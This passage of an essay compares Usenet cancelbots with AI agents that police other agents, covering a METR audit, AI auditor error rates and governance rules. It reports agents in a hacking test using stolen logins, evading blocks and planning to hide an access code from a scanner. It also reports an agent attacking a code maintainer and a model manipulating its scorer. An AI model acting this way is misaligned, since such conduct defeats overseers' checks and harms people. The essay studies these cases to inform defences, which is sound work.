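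The investigators had no comparable test for motives. The figure of 97 is not very reliable, because it is one AI model's reading of another's reasoning, and the investigators had already caught the auditing model being too sympathetic. Their finding that no agent warned a person is more reliable, because an actual warning would have left a second trace with whoever received it, though the search could have missed a passing thought about warning someone.

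OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR stated that, except where the report said so, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also admitted that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future had affected some of its wording. Usenet's cancellers posted a copy of what they had deleted so that anyone could check their judgement, but outsiders cannot repeat METR's audit without the transcripts.

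METR thought that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes, but that an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

### How many false alarms an AI auditor raises

The July transcripts came without correct answers to check against, so nobody can calculate the auditing agents' error rate from them. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) used an older METR collection of transcripts that people had labelled for misbehaviour. They gave the transcripts to several models, including GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and compared the models' answers with the human labels.

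The study covered two kinds of misbehaviour. Reward hacking means cheating to get a good score. In one example, a model asked to write a program changed the grading function so that every answer would pass, and every auditor recognised this as cheating. Sandbagging means hiding an ability by doing badly on purpose. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

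As with cancelbots, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common the misbehaviour is. The table applies the sandbagging figures to 10,000 transcripts, using invented values for the share that contain sandbagging.

| Transcripts with sandbagging | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 800 | 200 | 450 | 64% |
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
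| 10 (0.1%) | 8 | 2 | about 500 | 1.6% |

In the last row, a person would have to read roughly 500 transcripts to find eight real cases and would still miss two. An auditor that automatically shut down every agent it flagged would stop more than 60 innocent agents for each guilty one.

Hall and Thompson concluded that the auditors they tested were not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but were extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The estimate corrects for the known error rates. If p is the true share of sandbagging and f is the share of transcripts that the auditor flags, then

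f = 0.8p + 0.05(1 − p), so p = (f − 0.05) / 0.75

In the second row, the auditor flags 575 of 10,000 transcripts, so f is 0.0575 and the formula correctly gives 1%. The formula works only if the error rates are the same for the new transcripts as for the old ones. If the real false-positive rate were 6%, the auditor would flag about 674 transcripts and the estimate would rise to 2.3%, more than twice the true rate. So for rare misbehaviour, even an estimate of the average needs a fresh sample that people have labelled.

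The sandbagging cases were also somewhat artificial, because the people who made them typically instructed a model to sabotage its task and then edited those instructions out of its reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being instructed to might leave different traces.

Hall and Thompson had only begun to study whether a model is lenient towards others from the same company. METR's audit depended on the answer, because one OpenAI model was judging another and sometimes other copies of itself. Using a model from a different company would be the obvious precaution, but it might not always work, since two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspected that a different prompt would have worked, but they stayed close to METR's wording to keep the results comparable.

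### Blocking, removing and vetoing

A defence that blocks an agent can act before a person reads a report. Hugging Face had several automatic defences in July, though they were ordinary security checks and not AI agents. It blocked some of OpenAI's agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server, and a scanner rejected files that contained secret access codes. The agents tried to get round the block by connecting through other machines, and one planned to disguise an access code so that the scanner would not recognise it. To request access to a private dataset, another agent chose a stolen login from an account that looked well established, because the dataset's owner was more likely to approve the request.

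On 13 July, Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out of its systems. This worked at once because the company owned the machines and could cancel the stolen credentials. One agent noticed that its login no longer worked and told the others on the message board not to use it. But most of the agents had stopped running more than a day earlier, probably because something at OpenAI's end had shut them down. The lockout therefore doesn't show how well the company would have done against the full group.

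OpenAI had filters, which it calls cyber classifiers, to stop people from using its models for hacking. It had turned them off for the test because the test consisted of hacking. METR thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack, though it did not study this. Because the filters block requests by subject, they also interfered with the audit, in which agents had to read about hacking. METR called it crucial that OpenAI provided GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters for the audit.

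The agents on the message board also restrained each other at times. They developed conventions such as HOLD, STOP and VETO, which any of them could post. One agent found that it could send email from a machine the group had hijacked, and asked the others for consent to write to the owner of a private dataset and request access. An agent called 38148c vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it, though nothing forced it to. Yet 38148c had itself found the stolen Hugging Face logins the group was using, and a way to read files on the company's server. METR found other cases in which ethical doubts led to small changes, but such doubts rarely limited what the agents did.

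Some agents tried to delete or edit messages on the board. METR saw no attempt succeed but could not rule out that some had. The agents chose their own names, so a name alone was weak evidence of who had written a message. Nineteen agents published cryptographic keys on 13 July and began signing their messages, as NoCeM's issuers had done on Usenet. By the end of that day they had signed 429 messages, a tiny share of the total.

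Agents on open platforms can already make changes that affect everyone. Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents whose creator, Matt Schlicht, said he had not written a single line of its code. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the site had more than 1.5 million registered agents in less than a week, and they had posted more than 100,000 messages. One agent reportedly found a bug in the site's code and described it in a forum for agents, and others wrote and installed a repair. The repair changed the site for every user, though it was maintenance rather than moderation because the agents removed nobody's posts.

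The moderation bots on Reddit and Wikipedia remove people's contributions and can also remove an AI agent's. An AI agent that reads the content it polices and can also run code brings a further risk. AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) reported that attackers could turn popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI against the users who relied on them for defence.

People who enforce rules against agents can become targets too. Skirvin had warned cancelbot operators to expect hostile email from the people whose posts they deleted. In February 2026, a maintainer of matplotlib, a free software library for drawing graphs, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted, and the agent then published an attack on the maintainer. The maintainer had deleted nothing and was only deciding what to accept into the project, which is about as limited as a binding decision can be.

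## Which lessons carry over to AI agents

On Usenet, taking part cost almost nothing, anyone could forge a name, nobody had authority over the whole network, one cancel could reach most servers, and a mistaken deletion was hard to reverse. If AI agents work under the same conditions, the agents that police them will probably have the same problems. Where the conditions differ, the lessons may need to be revised.

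Which lessons carry over depends largely on where the agents meet. Moltbook, Reddit and Wikipedia each have an owner who can remove an account. Email and Mastodon connect servers that different people run. On the open web, an agent can visit any public site, and each site's operator can block it only from that site.

| Condition | Usenet | Platform with an owner | Email and federated networks | Open web |
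|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part is cheap | yes | yes, unless the owner limits accounts | yes | yes |
| Names are easy to forge | yes | less so, but logins can leak | a server can prove its domain, but others must trust it about its users | yes, unless the agent signs its requests |
| Nobody has general authority | yes | no, the owner decides | yes | yes |
| One act reaches everyone | on servers that carried out cancels | on that platform | only where servers share a filter or blocklist | rarely |
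| Mistakes can be undone | partly, by reposting | usually for posts | for messages a server has held back | depends on the act |

### Cheap accounts and borrowed names

Joining an agent network is at least as easy as joining Usenet was. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million agent accounts, or roughly 88 each. Ford, drawing on work by Kollock and Smith, argues that Usenet could govern itself while regulars recognised each other and newcomers arrived slowly enough to learn the customs. Moltbook never had such a period, since its accounts appeared within days.

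Defence may now cost more, though. A cancelbot could check a header for almost nothing, whereas METR's auditing agents used about $300 of credits per transcript.

Forgery is still easy by default, because the sender of a web request normally writes the header line that names the program making it, just as Usenet's posters wrote their own From lines. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes a remedy that resembles NoCeM's signatures. The bot signs each request, and its operator publishes the verification key at a fixed place on its own domain. Adoption has only begun. Meta's Muse started signing some requests around 12 October, but few carried a signature by the end of the month, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026).

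The signature identifies Muse but not the person using it. *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), a post by Cloudflare, which protects web sites from unwanted traffic, describes this as a general problem because a site sees only the agent between it and the user. If one customer misuses Muse, a site can tolerate the misuse or block Muse for everyone. Usenet's administrators had the same choice with UUNET. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports on a way to avoid this choice, a code called a Hashed User ID that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent.

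This would be an improvement on the death penalty, but it would reduce privacy, because a code that stays the same lets a site follow one person from visit to visit, even without a name. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks what identification means for the people behind the agents. Noble (2026) defends automated access to public information in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, because people use it to find, preserve and analyse what is online. A site that admitted only signed agents could shut out a small archive along with the impostors.

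### Authority, reach and repair

Platforms with an owner differ from Usenet most in authority. Hugging Face could lock out OpenAI's agents without asking anyone. Relations between platforms are more like Usenet. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between them. No single standards body will fill that gap. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, lists eight organisations working on different parts of the problem, including the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. These organisations can agree on how an agent proves its identity, but that does not settle who may block it.

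Control over AI models has no parallel on Usenet. In mid-2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, this effectively disabled both models for every customer. No government could have switched off every newsreader this way, nor could one switch off a model that people run on their own computers.

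Cancel messages spread across Usenet because servers passed them on and carried them out. The open web has no such command, so an agent that objects to a stranger's page can complain or break in, as Welchia did, but has no way to make every server delete the page. On Mastodon or in email, a block affects only one server's users unless other servers copy it.

Defenders that share a model could shut an agent out of many sites without anyone ordering it, much as a single cancel message could delete a post across Usenet. Suppose ten sites each run a defender that wrongly blocks 1% of honest agents. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten block the same honest agent is 0.01¹⁰, which is practically zero. If all ten defenders use the same model with similar instructions, the chance could be close to 1%. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) recommends using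 a variety of underlying models for similar reasons.

Repairing damage is easier than it was on Usenet when only posts are involved, but harder in nearly every other case. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose "rollbacks", tools for voiding what an agent has done, and point out that banks already void fraudulent payments. But nobody can roll back an injury caused by a robot. Some of a defender's mistakes can't be undone either. If it blocks an honest agent that has bought a non-refundable flight but not yet booked the hotel, the room may be gone by the time it unblocks the agent the next day.

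Chan and colleagues also warn that developers may supervise their agents less if someone else will undo the damage. Chris Lewis's group made the same complaint about providers who relied on the spam cancellers. The tools for catching and undoing such damage are still rudimentary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for agents as less mature at detecting and remedying harmful behaviour.

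### Seven candidate rules

The comparison holds well enough outside owned platforms to suggest some rules for defender agents. Each comes from a particular failure or success.

1. Act on a narrow, public criterion. The limit of 20 on the Breidbart Index let a stranger check a cancel, and mostly kept cancellers away from opinions.
2. Get permission from the affected site. Garzik's objection to Clean-News was that its cancels would escape to sites that had never agreed to them.
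3. Prove who is acting. The attackers of September 1996 could imitate the spam cancellers' labels because nothing tied a label to a person.
4. Have an operator whom people can reach. The operator of Cosmo Roadkill ignored complaints, and nobody could make the bot stop.
5. Prefer acts that someone can reverse. An editor can undo a Wikipedia bot's mistake in seconds.
6. Limit the rate. A cap of 30 messages would have ended ARMM's flood early.
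7. Do not react automatically to other defenders' output. Two Wikipedia bots reverted each other 396 times because of a bug in one of them.

On Usenet almost all such rules were voluntary, but a site can now enforce several of them itself. It can refuse a removal request that has no valid signature, comes from a defender it has not approved, exceeds an hourly limit, or lacks evidence that the post meets the criterion. It has much less control over whether the operator answers mail.

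Chan and colleagues' proposals are the most useful for the third, fourth and fifth rules. One is identity binding, which means verifying a person's or company's legal identity and linking it to an agent, though not necessarily in public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only when somebody needs legal redress. They also propose separate channels for agents, which a site could close during an attack without shutting out people.

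*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to find an agent's operator without registering every agent in advance. An investigator puts distinctive text, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The company that runs the agent can then search its records for the canary and find the account. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them. For hostile operators, investigators can use canaries that carry their signal in the meaning of the text, so that it survives paraphrase. An agent that strips these out does its own task worse. The method works only if a company keeps records and is willing to search them, so it can't trace an agent on somebody's own computer.

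A verified identity doesn't guarantee good conduct, and certificates can mislead. Chan and colleagues cite TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified sites, presumably because dubious sites had the most to gain from a certificate.

For the sixth rule, Hammond and colleagues suggest enforced pauses when a group of agents exceeds set limits, as when exchanges halted trading during the flash crash of 2010. They are less helpful on the seventh. They warn about feedback loops between agents, but they also suggest that networks of agents could help detect threats, and the agents in such a network would constantly read each other's alarms.

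Neither proposal covers the first rule in much detail. Chan and colleagues note that how to undo a decision is a separate question from when to undo it. That is a fair limit for a paper on infrastructure, but most of the quarrel on Usenet was about when a decision should be undone.

Good rules may also fail to spread. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) describes a hypothetical in which the captains of a hundred fishing boats hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back. The other ten return with a catch, and next time fewer captains may heed the warning. The example concerns AI agents in general, but defenders face the same temptation to ignore rules. A defender that asks permission and limits its rate will remove less spam than one that doesn't, and a site overrun with spam may prefer the careless defender. Many sites made that choice with Cosmo Roadkill. The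 rules will therefore last longer where sites refuse acts that break them than where sites rely on the defender's restraint.

### Two defenders that take each other for spammers

Suppose two companies each run a defender agent, Ash and Birch, on the same forum. Each agent looks for spam and posts a warning that quotes it. When Ash posts a warning about an advertisement, Birch finds the advertisement's text in the post, classifies the post as spam and warns people about Ash. Ash then finds the same text in Birch's warning and posts a warning about Birch. If each reply takes two seconds, the forum has 1,800 new warnings after an hour.

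More defenders make the problem much worse. If ten of them watch the forum and each answers every warning from the other nine, one warning produces 9 answers, those produce 81 more, and the fifth round alone has 59,049.

This can happen without a bug in either program. In April 2011, two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs kept setting their prices based on each other's until a biology textbook was on sale for $23,698,655.93, as Baronchelli recounts. If Ash and Birch could also block accounts, the loop would stop as soon as the faster one blocked the other, and the forum would lose a defender. A spammer who understood this could post an advertisement just to start the loop.

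It would be better for Ash to report Birch once to a person, such as Birch's operator or the forum's owner, than to ignore everything Birch signs. If Ash ignored those posts, anyone who took over Birch could post whatever they liked without Ash responding. Usenet's `$alz` rule would let the forum discard duplicate warnings about the advertisement, but not a warning about a warning, because that has a new target and therefore a new ID.

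### A trusted defender's stolen key

If 200 independent forums let Birch remove spam and an attacker copies Birch's private key, the forums will carry out the attacker's removal requests because the signatures are valid. The signature check is meant to keep impostors out, but it can't distinguish the attacker from Birch.

Theft on this scale is plausible. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that a misconfigured database at Moltbook exposed 1.5 million authentication tokens, the codes that let software log in as a particular agent. Chan and colleagues also accept that people can steal agents' IDs.

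The number of posts that each forum loses is at most

r × (d + v)

where r is the number of removals it allows per hour, d the hours until somebody notices, and v the hours until the forum stops accepting the key. With a limit of 30 an hour, four hours to notice and two to revoke the key, each forum loses up to 180 posts. With no limit and one removal a second, it loses 21,600. The forums have to apply the limit themselves, because the attacker has Birch's key but need not run Birch's software.

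A public criterion for removing posts would also help, if the forums checked that each removal met it. But if the criterion were only that a post had 20 copies, an attacker's program could easily post 19 copies of a victim's message and then remove it. The forums should therefore count only copies from accounts that belong to the same operator, which requires some form of identity binding.

If Birch's ordinary key could also approve a new key, an attacker who stole it could replace it and lock out the real operator. The operator therefore needs a second key, kept offline, that can only revoke the first. Meanwhile, the victims will blame Birch. Hammond and colleagues mention that weak authentication makes such false-flag attacks easier, but a stolen key is arguably worse, because the attacker's actions carry Birch's genuine signature, which the operator then has to explain.

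### Can a model's judgement replace a count?

Skirvin and Lewis counted copies partly because their programs could not interpret a post's content. A language model can recognise a fraud the first time somebody posts it. Counting also fails against an opponent that never repeats itself. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) compares the old bot networks to megaphones that repeated one script. A swarm of AI agents can use thousands of distinct personas and adjust to the replies it gets. If it never repeated a message, every message would score 1 on the Breidbart Index. On this view, the volume rule was needed only because software was weak, and a defender that relied on it now would miss nearly all the messages that matter.

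Counting identical texts will not catch a competent swarm. But on Usenet, the count let anyone, including the post's author, check whether a deletion had followed the rule without trusting the canceller. A model's verdict gives them nothing comparable to check, and METR's auditing agents showed how a model can be persuaded by the agents it is judging.

An agent that judges other agents' text can also be manipulated by that text. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways to manipulate language models. They then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When told that another model would do the scoring, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases, and got a score of 1,000 on a scale from 0 to 10. It never tried this when told that people would score the reviews. Both models are old, but the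 AI Now Institute reported in 2026 that attackers could turn much newer agents against their users.

It would be better to let models find suspicious activity but require a checkable fact before anyone outside the site acts on it. That fact could be the number of accounts one operator controls, which stays the same however the posts are reworded. Moltbook's average of 88 accounts per operator would be a natural starting point for debating a limit. No such limit would catch single fraudulent posts, so the site that carries them should judge their content, since it can hear the author's side.

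### Is there time to ask?

The organisers of a Usenet Death Penalty gave a provider about a week to respond, whereas US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes during the flash crash. Kolt (2026) argues that monitoring and enforcement might not work for AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. If an attack is over before anyone can read an email, a defender that waits for permission will act too late to protect anyone, and an appeal procedure will mainly benefit the attacker.

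Consent can come before the attack, however. NoCeM's subscribers chose in advance whose notices to act on and for which kinds of abuse, and their servers then acted in seconds. Appeals can come afterwards if the action is temporary. A defender could suspend an agent for an hour, and the suspension would lapse unless a person confirmed it. With error rates like those Hall and Thompson found, most alarms about rare misbehaviour are false. A suspension would shut out each innocent agent for an hour, rather than indefinitely as an automatic ban would. Even an hour's suspension can do serious harm, and an attacker might provoke one after another, so the site would need to limit suspensions too.

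Speed is also a reason for caution, because a fast defender makes its mistakes fast.

This reply does not work when nobody has asked the machines' owners for permission. If thousands of hijacked cameras are attacking a hospital, the hospital can block their traffic but has no agreement with the cameras' owners. Requiring permission means some attacks will last longer than if a stranger broke into the cameras and switched them off. That added harm is probably worth accepting, given what Welchia and BrickerBot did to bystanders.

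### Do owners make vigilantes irrelevant?

Usenet's users seem to have settled the question of volunteer enforcement by leaving. Ford describes how they moved to moderated mailing lists, and then to commercial platforms that could ban, filter and delete. The owners of those platforms can do directly everything that cancelbot operators could do only through forgery. Today's agents also depend on companies that supply their models and computers, and any of these companies can cut them off, so a volunteer who wanted to police agents would have little to add.

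This is mostly true on a single platform, where Wikipedia's approved bots are the better comparison. But an owner has power only over its own platform. The newsletter Hyperdimensional suggests that swarms could combine models from different companies and spread over dozens of cloud providers, which would make them extremely hard to dismantle. Each owner would see, and could remove, only a fragment. Somebody would have to put the fragments together and ask the operators of other sites to act, as Cancelmoose did.

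Whoever polices AI agents may well be a company or coalition rather than a volunteer. According to Rijo, a new coalition is taking agent identity to the IETF, but its members are unnamed. Cancelmoose was also anonymous, but took complaints. A large company is easier to sue than an anonymous volunteer, but a site may find it harder to refuse the company's decisions if most of its visitors arrive through the company's services.

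Baronchelli would rather divide the power among different institutions, as financial markets do. His test is whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to remedy the harm. Usenet failed that test because the people who could delete posts had no duty to answer to those they harmed. An owner responsible for only one platform could also fail it.
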